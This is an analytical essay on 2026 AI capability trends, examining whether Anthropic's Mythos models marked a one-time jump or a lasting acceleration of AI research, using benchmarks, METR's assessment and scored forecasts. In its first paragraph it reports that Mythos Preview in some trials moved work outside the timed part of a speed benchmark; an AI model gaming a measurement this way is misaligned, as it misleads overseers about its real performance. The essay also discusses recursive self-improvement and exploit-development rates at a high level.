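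Anthropic's tests of AI research skills show a large step from Opus 4.6, but they needed a correction too. One measures how much a model can speed up the training of a small language model. In April, the average speedup was 34-fold for Opus 4.6 and 52-fold for Mythos Preview. Anthropic later discovered that the runs had used different processors, and on a single type the figures were 31 and 61. The error had made the step look smaller than it was. (In some trials Mythos Preview also moved work outside the timed part of the program, and Anthropic excluded those.)

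### The jump in hacking skills

The evidence for a jump is stronger in cybersecurity, although the first outside analyses did not find one. In May, *How good is Mythos?* pooled the available cyber tests and put Mythos Preview less than a month ahead of the trend, slightly behind GPT-5.5. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks into a cyber index and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. It put GPT-5.5 about three months ahead.

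One reason for the difference is that the model had two versions. Some testers had used an early version that was close to GPT-5.5, and Anthropic's partners received a much stronger one in April. When the May analysis appeared, no model had completed Cooling Tower, AISI's harder simulated network attack. The April version later completed it in three of ten attempts.

The other reason is saturation. Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known software flaws, and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. The May analysis treated this small gap as its best evidence against a large jump. Epoch AI considers CyberGym essentially saturated, because its instructions don't specify clearly enough which flaw the model must use. Newer, harder tests showed larger differences between models. On ExploitBench, which gives up to 16 points for progress towards a working attack on a browser component,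 Anthropic reports averages of 9.9 for Mythos Preview and 3.7 for Opus 4.7.

All-or-nothing scoring made the gap look larger in another test, where models tried to exploit flaws in the Firefox browser. Mythos Preview produced a full working exploit in 70.8% of 250 trials, against 1.2% for Opus 4.7. When partial successes were also counted, the figures were 86.8% and 35.2%. Almost every full success in Anthropic's first run relied on the same two bugs, so the 250 trials provide much less evidence than 250 independent trials would. Mythos Preview was still well ahead of older models after Anthropic removed those bugs.

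The evidence that the model was a large advance is weaker for finding flaws than for exploiting them. Epoch AI found that in April, 21 organisations reported 142% more serious vulnerabilities than the 2025 baseline, and in May 262% more. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in usage credits, so part of the rise may come from more searching. In curl, which is heavily audited, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

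### What an analyst could have concluded in April

Based on the evidence available in April, Anthropic's best model was probably several months ahead of the company's earlier trend. There was no good reason to conclude that the pace of progress had changed, because analysts couldn't tell a jump from an acceleration using one model or the slope ratios. There was also little evidence of an industry-wide break, because Mythos Preview had no public index score and its advantage over other companies' models varied from test to test.

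The useful step at that point was to write down predictions for the next record-setting Claude model. Its surplus would be about the same if there had been a jump, and larger if there had been an acceleration.

### Why Opus 4.7 did not settle the question

Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reports that Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on 16 April and conceded that it was weaker than Mythos Preview. Opus 4.7 was 1.0 AECI point above the old trend line, within ordinary scatter. Opus 4.8, which followed, was also on trend. On a reduced set of 11 evaluations, Anthropic scored it at 155.5, compared with 154.1 for Opus 4.7 and 158.3 for Mythos Preview.

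A weaker model released later doesn't undo the jump, because the frontier is the best model a developer has. For the same reason, Anthropic leaves models like Opus 4.7 out of its slope ratios. Mythos Preview also belonged to a new, larger class of model. It cost about five times as much to use, and Todd infers from this that it was about five times as big. If a company's usual models improve by 13.6 points a year and it adds a larger class that scores 5 points higher, its best score jumps by 5 points while the usual models stay on their old trend line.

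Opus 4.7 is more informative about the cause. It was on the trend line, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, took this as a sign that Mythos Preview was above the line because it was larger. If better methods had suddenly improved everything Anthropic trained, Opus 4.7 should have been above the line too, unless Anthropic had trained it before those methods were ready. Opus 4.7 came out too soon after Mythos Preview to show whether Mythos Preview was speeding up Anthropic's research.

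### Mythos 5 and the models after it

The first proper test came on 9 June with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic also released to the public, with more safeguards, as Claude Fable 5. At the old pace, the score should have risen 2.3 points in the 63 days since Mythos Preview. At 1.86 times that pace it should have risen 4.4 points, and at 4.3 times, about 10. Anthropic measured a gain of 2.4 points, from 158.9 to 161.3.

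| Model | Date in 2026 | AECI | Points above the old line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 7 April | 158.9 | 5.8 |
| Opus 4.7 | 16 April | 154.1 | 1.0 |
| Mythos 5 | 9 June | 161.3 | about 5.8 |
| Opus 5 | July | 162.1 | about 5 |

The last two surpluses are rough, since they assume the gap between the old line and Mythos Preview stayed the same when Anthropic refitted the index. Still, the surplus neither grows nor disappears, as we would expect after a jump. Anthropic describes the pattern as the trend since Claude 3 Opus, "simply shifted up" by the Mythos Preview jump.

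The measurement is too imprecise to exclude a mild acceleration. The 95% interval for Mythos 5 runs from 157.3 to 165.4. That range includes the score of about 163 expected from growth at 1.86 times the old pace, although the score of about 169 expected at 4.3 times is well outside it. Anthropic also compared Mythos 5 with the highest-scoring version of Mythos Preview, and comparing it with a weaker version would have shown a larger gain.

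METR ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model generally did better than an early version of Mythos Preview and solved some tasks that no public model had solved. METR couldn't find the upper limit of the model's abilities. It still judged the results consistent with a roughly on-trend advance, based partly on information from Anthropic.

In July, Opus 5 became the first Opus model above the old trend, so the higher level was not confined to the Mythos class for long. Anthropic gave it 162.1 points, nominally a new record but statistically indistinguishable from Mythos 5's 161.3. Anthropic saw no sign of a further change of slope, but called the picture inconclusive. It left Opus 5 out of the slope calculation as a non-frontier model, despite the higher score. Including Opus 5 wouldn't have strengthened the case for an acceleration, because a gain of 3.2 points between April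 and July is a rate of only 10 to 14 points a year.

The public index is a separate check on the industry's frontier. When Fable 5 came out, LeoDex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5* reported a score of 161, two points above GPT-5.5 Pro. Epoch AI later refitted the index, and Fable 5's score became 162.5, within a point of the value extrapolated from earlier records. So Fable 5, which was slightly stronger than Mythos Preview and released to everyone two months after it, set a new record that was in line with the industry's trend.

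Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, reports that they did better than their predecessors on most tests. It describes the model's ability to speed up AI research inside the company as in line with current trends.

By the autumn, results from the public models were evidence of a lasting jump of about five months on Anthropic's own trend and a clearer jump in exploit development, but they showed no break in the industry's general trend. They ruled out the most extreme reading of the April chart, though Anthropic's progress could still have become somewhat faster. METR, which had data on the company's internal models, reported in November that it had.

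## Finding the cause of a faster trend

METR's researchers wanted to know how much Anthropic's progress had sped up and why. Benchmark scores alone can't show the cause, because a trend bends upward in much the same way whether a developer buys more chips, hires more researchers or gets help from its own models. Forecasts depend on the cause, since some causes run out within a year or two while others could reinforce themselves.

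### What each cause predicts

| Cause | Likely path of later releases | Where to look for it |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute grows faster than before | Steeper until spending growth returns to normal, then the old slope | Compute used in each training run |
| A larger class of model | One jump, then the old slope | Prices and model sizes, and whether smaller models also rise above the trend |
| A new training method | Steeper while the developer scales it up, then slower | The method's share of training compute |
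| More staff | A little steeper while hiring outpaces its old rate | Headcount |
| AI doing part of the research | Steeper with each generation, unless something else holds research back | How staff use AI, and which advances depended on it |

A new training method usually starts with a small share of the compute, so a developer can scale it up much faster than the total budget. Suppose total training compute grows fivefold a year, and reinforcement learning starts at 1% of it and grows 25-fold a year. Its share reaches 5% after one year and 25% after two. A third year of 25-fold growth would take more than the whole budget, so reinforcement learning can then grow only about as fast as the budget does. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on METR's January 2026 update, applies this reasoning to time horizons. It estimates that time horizons are growing about tenfold a year, compared with roughly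 threefold before 2024, and predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027.

AI that speeds up AI research could have the opposite effect. Suppose the first generation of models takes 12 months to develop, and each generation makes research 1.2 times as fast as the one before. The second generation then takes 10 months, the third 8.3 and the fourth 6.9. An endless series of these intervals adds up to only 72 months, so on paper progress becomes infinitely fast after six years. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that this result requires the time per generation to fall rapidly towards zero. If training and testing a model always takes at least six months, the intervals stop shrinking and progress never becomes infinitely fast. Growth can also be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite. An analyst with a year of data would struggle to tell any of these paths from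 an ordinary acceleration.

Todd considered several possible causes of Mythos Preview's result, including a rise in compute that Anthropic couldn't sustain. He also considered that the result might be a fluke or that Anthropic might be catching up with its rivals, neither of which would involve a change in the pace of research. One of his clues from outside the companies is the price of compute. If algorithms improve rapidly while the supply of chips grows slowly, each chip becomes more useful and the price should rise. He thought prices might be starting to rise.

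### Anthropic's explanation for Mythos Preview

Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview attributed the above-trend gains to factors other than AI-accelerated research, but Anthropic was less confident of this than for any earlier model. Outsiders mostly attributed the gains to the model's size. *Over eight months of progress in two* raised the possibility of a lasting acceleration. A commenter replied that Mythos Preview looked like a one-time gain from a bigger model, because Opus 4.7 had continued the old trend.

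The strongest reason to suspect AI assistance was a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported that the model made them about four times as productive. Anthropic argued that a fourfold gain in productivity would speed up progress by less than a factor of two. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, and an AI assistant doesn't increase the amount they have.

To see what this argument requires, consider a simple model in which compute grows as before and the pace of progress is proportional to researchers' output raised to some power. If the power is 1, doubling the researchers' output doubles the pace. A lower power means that other inputs limit the pace.

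| Gain in researchers' output | Pace if the power is 0.3 | Pace if it is 0.5 | Pace if it is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.2× | 1.4× | 1.6× |
| 4× | 1.5× | 2.0× | 2.6× |
| 12× | 2.1× | 3.5× | 5.7× |

Anthropic's conclusion holds if the power is below 0.5. Nobody has measured it well, so the argument is reasonable but far from certain.

Ryan Greenblatt doubts the fourfold productivity gain. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he explains that, taken literally, the figure means Anthropic would be indifferent between having its AI tools and having no AI tools but technical staff who did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. He considers a gain of that size very unlikely and says he would radically shorten his forecast timelines if he believed it. *My picture of the present in AI*, published shortly before the Mythos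 announcement, put the speed-up in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6 times, up from 1.4 at the start of the year. If the pace of progress scales with the speed-up raised to a power between 0.3 and 0.5, a 1.6-fold speed-up raises that pace by only 15 to 26%.

Thomas Kwa of METR estimated the productivity gain from AI using code output instead of opinions. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity and not quality. Kwa (2026) assumed that each line was as good and as concise as before, then applied several standard economic models, which all implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. The assumption about conciseness is the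 weak point, since the gain would be smaller if AI writes more lines to do the same job. Kwa presents the result as his own opinion and notes that others at METR disagree.

His estimate is compatible with Anthropic's argument because he estimated researchers' output, while Anthropic estimated progress. In the simple model, doubling output multiplies the pace of progress by 1.2 to 1.4 if the power is between 0.3 and 0.5.

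Surveys are a poor basis for any of these calculations. In a May review, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research. The reviewers thought the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size and the way Anthropic had framed the questions, and because earlier METR research had shown that people answer such questions inaccurately. They also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

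A larger model remains the most convincing explanation for the April jump, given that Opus 4.7 was on trend. But even if Anthropic is right about April, AI could still have sped up the company's research later in the year.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

METR worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, figures for spending on AI agents, and internal surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR doesn't accept payment for such work. AI companies do give it access to models and free usage.

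On the AECI, the main measure, the scores of Anthropic's models have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani) reports that the company made roughly as much benchmark progress in that one year as it did from October 2023 to October 2025.

Based on all its evidence, METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. This range is wider than the index's statistical interval because that interval doesn't cover doubts about what the index measures. METR's summary, republished in German by uncutnews.ch as *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, says that most but not all of the project's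 staff reached this view, and that staff still disagree.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's compute kept growing each year, and this contributed to its progress. But growth at the old rate explains only the old slope, so something else must have made the trend steeper. This makes the acceleration more surprising. METR had expected that doubling the pace without faster compute growth would take a remarkable increase in other inputs, because each further advance tends to be harder to find.

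METR's best guess is that AI now causes about 80% of the acceleration, as Infobae reports, though METR calls this number very uncertain. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, without AI the company would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate.

AI helps mostly by assisting human researchers. METR understands that AI can't yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, but Anthropic's researchers described signs that this could change soon.

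The staff's own estimates were much higher. In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic's internal messaging system, employees who used the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average as without AI. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, this was double what they reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. A 12-fold gain is consistent with a doubled pace in the simple model if the power is about 0.3. However, METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because employees put little effort into their answers and because faster individuals don't necessarily make a faster company.

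### What Anthropic removed from the report

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before publication. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR could still publish its overall conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and indicate which findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic also refused a small number of requests for data.

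Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing exactly what is driving the speed-up would expose commercial secrets and show other companies how to go faster.

As a result, outsiders can assess the size of the acceleration better than its cause. They can at least compare the measured growth in the index with Anthropic's published scores. But the 80% share is a judgement based mostly on evidence they can't see, and METR says that even its own researchers and Anthropic's are very unsure how that evidence fits together. Ruling out compute doesn't identify the cause either, because a better training method devised mainly by people would also raise the slope without more compute.

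### How unreleased models changed the picture

Through the summer, Anthropic's public models had looked like the result of a single jump. METR's data included three more models that Anthropic had not released when the report came out. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August–September and Model 4 in September–October.

The table shows how far above the old trend Anthropic's best model should be after a single jump and under a lasting acceleration, assuming the old trend was 13.6 points a year.

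| Date in 2026 | After one jump | At 1.9 times the old pace since October 2025 | Public models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | 5.8 | about 6 | 5.8 |
| 9 June | 5.8 | about 8 | about 5.8 |
| July | 5.8 | about 10 | about 5 |
| October | 5.8 | about 12 | – |

By July, a jump fitted the public scores better than a steeper slope did, but adding the internal models reversed that. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that with public models alone, one could argue for a jump at Mythos and no other change, but that the internal scores rule this out. (RSI means recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.) The estimated slope ratio rose as newer models were added, from at least 1.5 in the Claude Opus 5.5 system card to about 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 card, and then to 1.9 once METR added the unreleased models.

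A jump could explain part of the faster trend. Adding 5.8 points to a year of ordinary progress gives 19.4 points, or about 1.4 times the old rate. This is close to the lower end of METR's interval, so a jump followed by a mild acceleration remains possible, but a jump with no acceleration is hard to reconcile with METR's estimate.

The internal scores call for caution because Anthropic produced them and nobody outside the company can retest the models. Mixing training dates with release dates could also inflate the surplus, but a two-month difference would add only about 2.3 points at the old pace, too little to raise the surplus from 6 to 12.

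In September, Anthropic's chief executive had already written in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had been advancing extremely fast since roughly the summer. He attributed recent advances mainly to AI's growing ability to build its successors. The timing fits the unreleased models better than the jump in April. But Amodei had seen the internal evidence, so his account doesn't independently confirm METR's.

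### Why METR's estimate may be too high or too low

METR lists three reasons why it may have overestimated the acceleration:

- Factors other than AI may have contributed more to Anthropic's research than METR assumed.
- The AECI concentrates on tasks whose results are easy to check.
- Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

The first of these affects the cause more than the measured slope. The third could considerably change the ratio of the new pace to the earlier one. If the new pace is 25.8 points a year and the normal earlier pace was 16 points instead of 13.6, the ratio falls from 1.9 to 1.6, even though the recent models are just as good.

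The focus on checkable tasks is the most serious obstacle to applying the result to AI in general. Models could improve twice as fast on these tasks while improving at the old rate on work with unclear goals. METR says it is more uncertain about how far the acceleration extends to such work.

It also lists three reasons why the figure may be too low. Some growth rates seem to have risen further very recently, so an average over the whole year would understate the current pace. Further automation of research could speed progress up again. Growth in AECI scores has sometimes understated growth in the models' real-world effects.

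METR found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. It is not confident in this finding because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail.

### Google DeepMind's steadier trend

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported the opposite result. It found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend. DeepMind credited this to increases in compute and in its own investment, much as outsiders had credited Mythos Preview's score to its size. If DeepMind is right, its next models should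 return to the old slope unless it keeps increasing those inputs faster than before.

In an interview published on 29 November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). This and the earlier statement could both be true, even though they seem to conflict. If each advance is harder to find than the last, a developer needs more and more research effort to keep the same pace. AI could supply that extra effort and contribute a large part of the gains while the trend stays straight. A steady trend therefore doesn't show that AI assistance has no effect. Kavukcuoglu may also have been describing something more recent than the October data.

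The two companies' results are compatible, because they are based on different indexes of progress and the companies may use AI differently. But DeepMind's result is a reason not to extend METR's finding to the whole industry. It also shows that AI can write most of a company's code without progress visibly speeding up, so the eightfold rise in merged code at Anthropic is weak evidence of faster progress.

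### What OpenAI's task figures measure

In November, OpenAI published figures on AI assistance in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). When given tasks that would take a person two to four hours, its agents completed an estimated 46% without help in October, up from 23% in March. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices.

These figures describe what goes into research, not how much faster OpenAI's models are improving. Suppose tasks of this length made up all of a researcher's work, and agents did 46% of it instantly. The remaining 54% would take as long as before, so the researcher would finish the same work 1.85 times as fast. The real gain for this kind of work is probably smaller, because people also spend time checking results and repairing failures, and researchers probably give agents the more suitable tasks.

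Success rates also ranged from 79% on monitoring training runs to 25% on writing the code that serves models to users. A project that needs both kinds of work will speed up less than you would expect from the 79% alone.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in real research. He finds that between June and October, the length of real tasks on which OpenAI's agents succeeded 80% of the time grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's time horizons predicted. This supports METR's own concern about well-specified tasks, but four months is a short period for a trend. Anthropic hasn't published comparable detail, so Naam uses little of its data and the finding is only indirect evidence about the company.

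### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Measurements like METR's affect Anthropic's obligations under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing severe risks. The policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and the Mythos Preview card describes this threshold as compressing two years of progress into one. Anterola and colleagues read the policy as requiring both that the pace double and that automation plausibly be a large part of the cause, so an analyst has to judge the trend's cause as well as its slope.

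In April, Anthropic concluded that it had not. In August, Anthropic said in its risk report that AI assistance made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed, according to Benzinga (2026). Anthropic had become less confident in that assessment because its most concrete tests were becoming too easy for its models. METR later compared the public report with a private version and other internal data, and said the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

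Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has now crossed the threshold, based on her reading of the November report and the policy. The main findings support her, since one year brought about as much progress as two earlier years and AI probably caused most of the acceleration. But METR's range of 1.3 to 3 includes values well below 2, so a doubling is likely but not established.

Whether Anthropic meets the threshold also depends on what it compares its current pace with. METR's doubling is relative to the company's earlier rate, while the August risk report compared the current pace with what it would be today without AI. On METR's central estimates, Anthropic is moving at 2.0 times its earlier rate and would be moving at about 1.2 times that rate without AI, so AI makes it about 1.7 times as fast. These estimates therefore meet a threshold based on the earlier trend but not one based on progress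 without AI. Anterola and colleagues' reading and the wording of the Mythos Preview card both fit the comparison with the earlier trend better, which favours Cotra's view.

McCandlish, who is also Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, did not say on 5 November whether the company had crossed the threshold. He said Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including its status under the policy. At the end of the month, Amodei proposed that legislation include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Depending on how lawmakers defined such a limit, regulators might need to know how much of a company's progress comes from AI. Most of Anthropic's evidence on this remains confidential.

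## Scoring earlier extrapolations against later releases

Anyone who accepts METR's finding about Anthropic will want to extend the steeper line into 2027. The accuracy of earlier extrapolations gives some idea of how far to trust that projection.

An analyst can score a forecast only if the forecaster wrote down enough beforehand: the curve, the date of the last data behind it, the version of the benchmark, and a range for the next record-setting model. Without the range, nobody can tell a miss from ordinary scatter. Forecasts on different scales also need a common unit, and months work well. For a time horizon,

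error in months = log₂(measured horizon ÷ predicted horizon) × doubling time in months

and for an index,

error in months = 12 × (measured score − predicted score) ÷ points per year

A positive error means the capability came earlier than predicted. The doubling time and yearly rate used to calculate the error are the forecaster's own, so a horizon twice as long as predicted counts as seven months early if the forecast assumed a seven-month doubling time, but three months early if it assumed a three-month doubling time.

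### METR's March 2025 trend

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), from METR, found in its first version that horizons doubled every 212 days, with a 95% interval from 171 to 249. The later version gives 207 days. The newest model in the first version was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released on 24 February 2025, with a horizon of 59 minutes.

Claude Opus 4.5 followed 273 days later. At one doubling every 212 days, that gap allows 1.29 doublings, so the trend predicts 59 × 2^1.29, or 144 minutes. METR measured 289 minutes on the same tasks, one doubling more than predicted, which puts the model seven months ahead of the trend.

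| Model | Predicted (minutes) | Old tasks (minutes) | Months early | New tasks (minutes) | Months early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 70 | 94 | 3 | 121 | 6 |
| GPT-5 | 101 | 138 | 3 | 214 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 144 | 289 | 7 | 320 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 183 | – | – | 719 | 14 |

The fairest comparison uses the old tasks, since METR made the forecast on them. The last row is very uncertain, because the interval of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6 corresponds to an error of 6 to 31 months. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet also makes the forecast look slightly better, because that model was already above METR's fitted line. Still, every model came earlier than forecast and the error grew, which suggests that the slope was too shallow.

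METR's interval for the slope would have given a range of 126 to 178 minutes for Opus 4.5. That range leaves out the scatter of individual releases and any later change of pace, so it is not a prediction range for a single model. Kwa and colleagues warned that changes of pace and doubts about real-world tasks accounted for most of their uncertainty.

The paper also gave a faster trend, based only on models from 2024, with a doubling every 104 days. Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in it because it rested on so few models. This faster trend would have predicted all four horizons to within about five weeks, if the first three are measured on the old tasks. That accuracy was partly luck, because the later version of the paper changed the doubling time to 143 days, and Opus 4.6 would have been more than five months ahead of that trend.

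A doubling time fitted to a long series changes slowly when the pace of progress changes. By January 2026, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the doubling time since 2019 had fallen only to 196 days, while the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days on the old tasks and 89 on the new ones.

Kwa and colleagues' main forecast was for when a model would reach a horizon of one month, or 167 working hours, and their 80% range was late 2028 to early 2031. Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours is 3.8 doublings short of that. A model would reach one month in April 2028 at 212 days per doubling, or in March 2027 at 104 days, both before the range begins.

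### Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2026

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra published forecasts for the end of the year on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. Her median for the longest 50% time horizon that METR would report was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. The record at the time was 4 hours 49 minutes, set by Opus 4.5. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, and she raised this somewhat in case the recent, faster trend was real.

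Three weeks later Anthropic released Opus 4.6, which measured 12 hours. Steady progress from Opus 4.5 to the 24 hours Cotra had forecast for December would have reached that level in July, so the new model was about five months early. By early March, Cotra considered her software forecasts much too conservative. She explains in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) that she didn't take the 12-hour figure literally. She gave more weight to the fact that Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of METR's 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. Her new guess for December was more than 100 hours.

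Neither number is easy to score, because METR doesn't give exact estimates above 16 hours with its current tasks. Cotra predicted in January that METR would need new tasks to measure even 24 hours.

Her forecast for Epoch AI's index held up much better. She predicted a rise from 154 to 169 by the end of the year, which implies about 160 in early June. Claude Fable 5 scored 161 when it came out on 9 June, less than a month ahead of that path. She made both forecasts on the same day, but the other one looked wrong within weeks. A release can be far ahead of trend on long software tasks and close to trend on a broad index, so a single miss doesn't show that a forecaster is wrong about AI progress in general.

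She also made ten forecasts about specific tasks. She gave five of them about an 80% chance of happening by the end of 2026 and five harder ones about 20%, so she expected five in all. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she checked them on 13 August:

- AI had finished a Pokémon game and had solved every problem at the year's International Mathematical Olympiad.
- It could probably make a simple visual novel.
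- It had found enough new mathematics to meet the "publishable paper" forecast in spirit, although its writing might not pass.
- It had not planned a wedding, and whether it could organise a child's birthday party was unclear.

That makes about four of the expected five, with 40% of the period left. Cotra judged that milestones were arriving 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted.

Still, she didn't automatically raise her 10% estimate for near-full automation of AI research by December. She had chosen the milestones partly because they were easy to specify, and tasks that are easy to specify tend to be easier for AI.

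### Forecasts that overshot

Forecasters have also expected too much. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores a survey of 421 people, most of whom expected AI to outperform humans at every task by 2030 or soon after. Their median forecasts for the end of 2025 were mixed:

| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
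| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

Some forecasters expected high scores on SWE-bench Verified because companies trained hard for the test and scores usually climb quickly towards the maximum. Both points were reasonable, but the forecast was too high. On Cybench, many forecasters thought companies would avoid reporting high scores that might attract scrutiny. Revenue was about six months ahead of the forecast by the formula above, using the forecast's implied doubling time, though the survey's starting figure was out of date.

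People who expected human-level AI before 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the others, but were not significantly more or less accurate. Cotra came third in the survey, but she overestimated almost every benchmark for 2025. A year later, she underestimated time horizons.

The scenario *AI 2027*, published by the forecasting group AI Futures Project in April 2025, also predicted faster progress than occurred. It described month by month how AI might come to automate its own research. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that the scenario's quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. Over nine months, that puts actual progress about three months behind the scenario. The largest benchmark miss was again on SWE-bench Verified, where the scenario predicted 85% by mid-2025 and the best model scored 74.5%.

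The 65% depends heavily on how the group combined the results. Averaging individual predictions instead of categories gives 75%, but nearly half of those predictions concern compute. The group's score for time horizons was 0.66 times the predicted pace using the curve it originally published, which contained an error, and 1.04 times using the corrected curve. The lower figure is the right one for judging what readers saw at the time, and the higher one for judging the underlying model.

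By August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the pace of progress at 70 to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. Part of that improvement may come from a change in the grading, which no longer included the mid-2025 benchmark predictions. After METR's November report, Zvi wrote that events were several months ahead of the scenario. *AI 2027* had AI making software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. METR's central figures imply that AI was making Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast, so progress seems closer to roughly on schedule than several months ahead, although the two speedups don't measure quite the same thing.

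### When a percentage reaches the ceiling

The best model scored about 5% on FrontierMath Tier 4, the benchmark's hardest set of problems, when Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

The average gain was 6.6 percentage points a month, so a straight line through the two scores predicts an impossible 104% for October. Some people in the survey on 2025 also made impossible forecasts, with RE-Bench scores above 1.82, the highest possible average according to the survey's notes.

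Forecasting on an ability scale and converting the result to a percentage avoids impossible scores. Cotra did this in January, when she worked out that 169 on Epoch AI's index would mean about 85% on FrontierMath's easier tiers. But the conversion can't recover the information lost when scores approach 100%. Suppose one forecaster had expected models to reach 95% on Tier 4 in March 2026 and another in September. Both would have predicted nearly full marks by the end of September, so a score of 97.6% wouldn't be enough to tell which forecaster understood the pace better. It would have been more useful to ask each of them when a model would first pass 50%. The error would then be measured in months, at a level where the benchmark still separates models well.

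### Extending a single jump

After the Mythos Preview announcement, *Over eight months of progress in two* estimated the model's horizon if the jump were the start of a new trend. The horizon had been doubling about every three months, and the paper divided that time by 4.28, the highest of Anthropic's slope ratios. This gave a doubling every 0.7 months, or 2.86 doublings in the two months since Opus 4.6. Starting from 12 hours, Mythos Preview's horizon would then be 87 hours.

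For the rest of 2026, the essay assumed a speed-up of about three times, or one doubling a month. Seven more doublings raise 87 hours to 11,136, which is more than five years of full-time human work. But nearly nine months remained after the April announcement, and nine doublings would give over 40,000 hours. Counting nine months instead of seven changes the forecast fourfold, so its exact value means very little.

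The essay called the numbers extremely uncertain and the scenario unlikely but not impossible. It described Mythos Preview as probably an outlier and noted that Opus 4.7 had landed on the old trend. The announcement could also easily have come earlier or later, which would have changed the apparent pace.

METR's tasks couldn't distinguish a horizon of 87 hours from one of 11,000 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, so a model with either horizon would pass nearly all of them. METR's interval for an early version of Mythos Preview ended at 55 hours. This is somewhat weak evidence against 87 hours, because the upper limit is unreliable and the final version may have been stronger.

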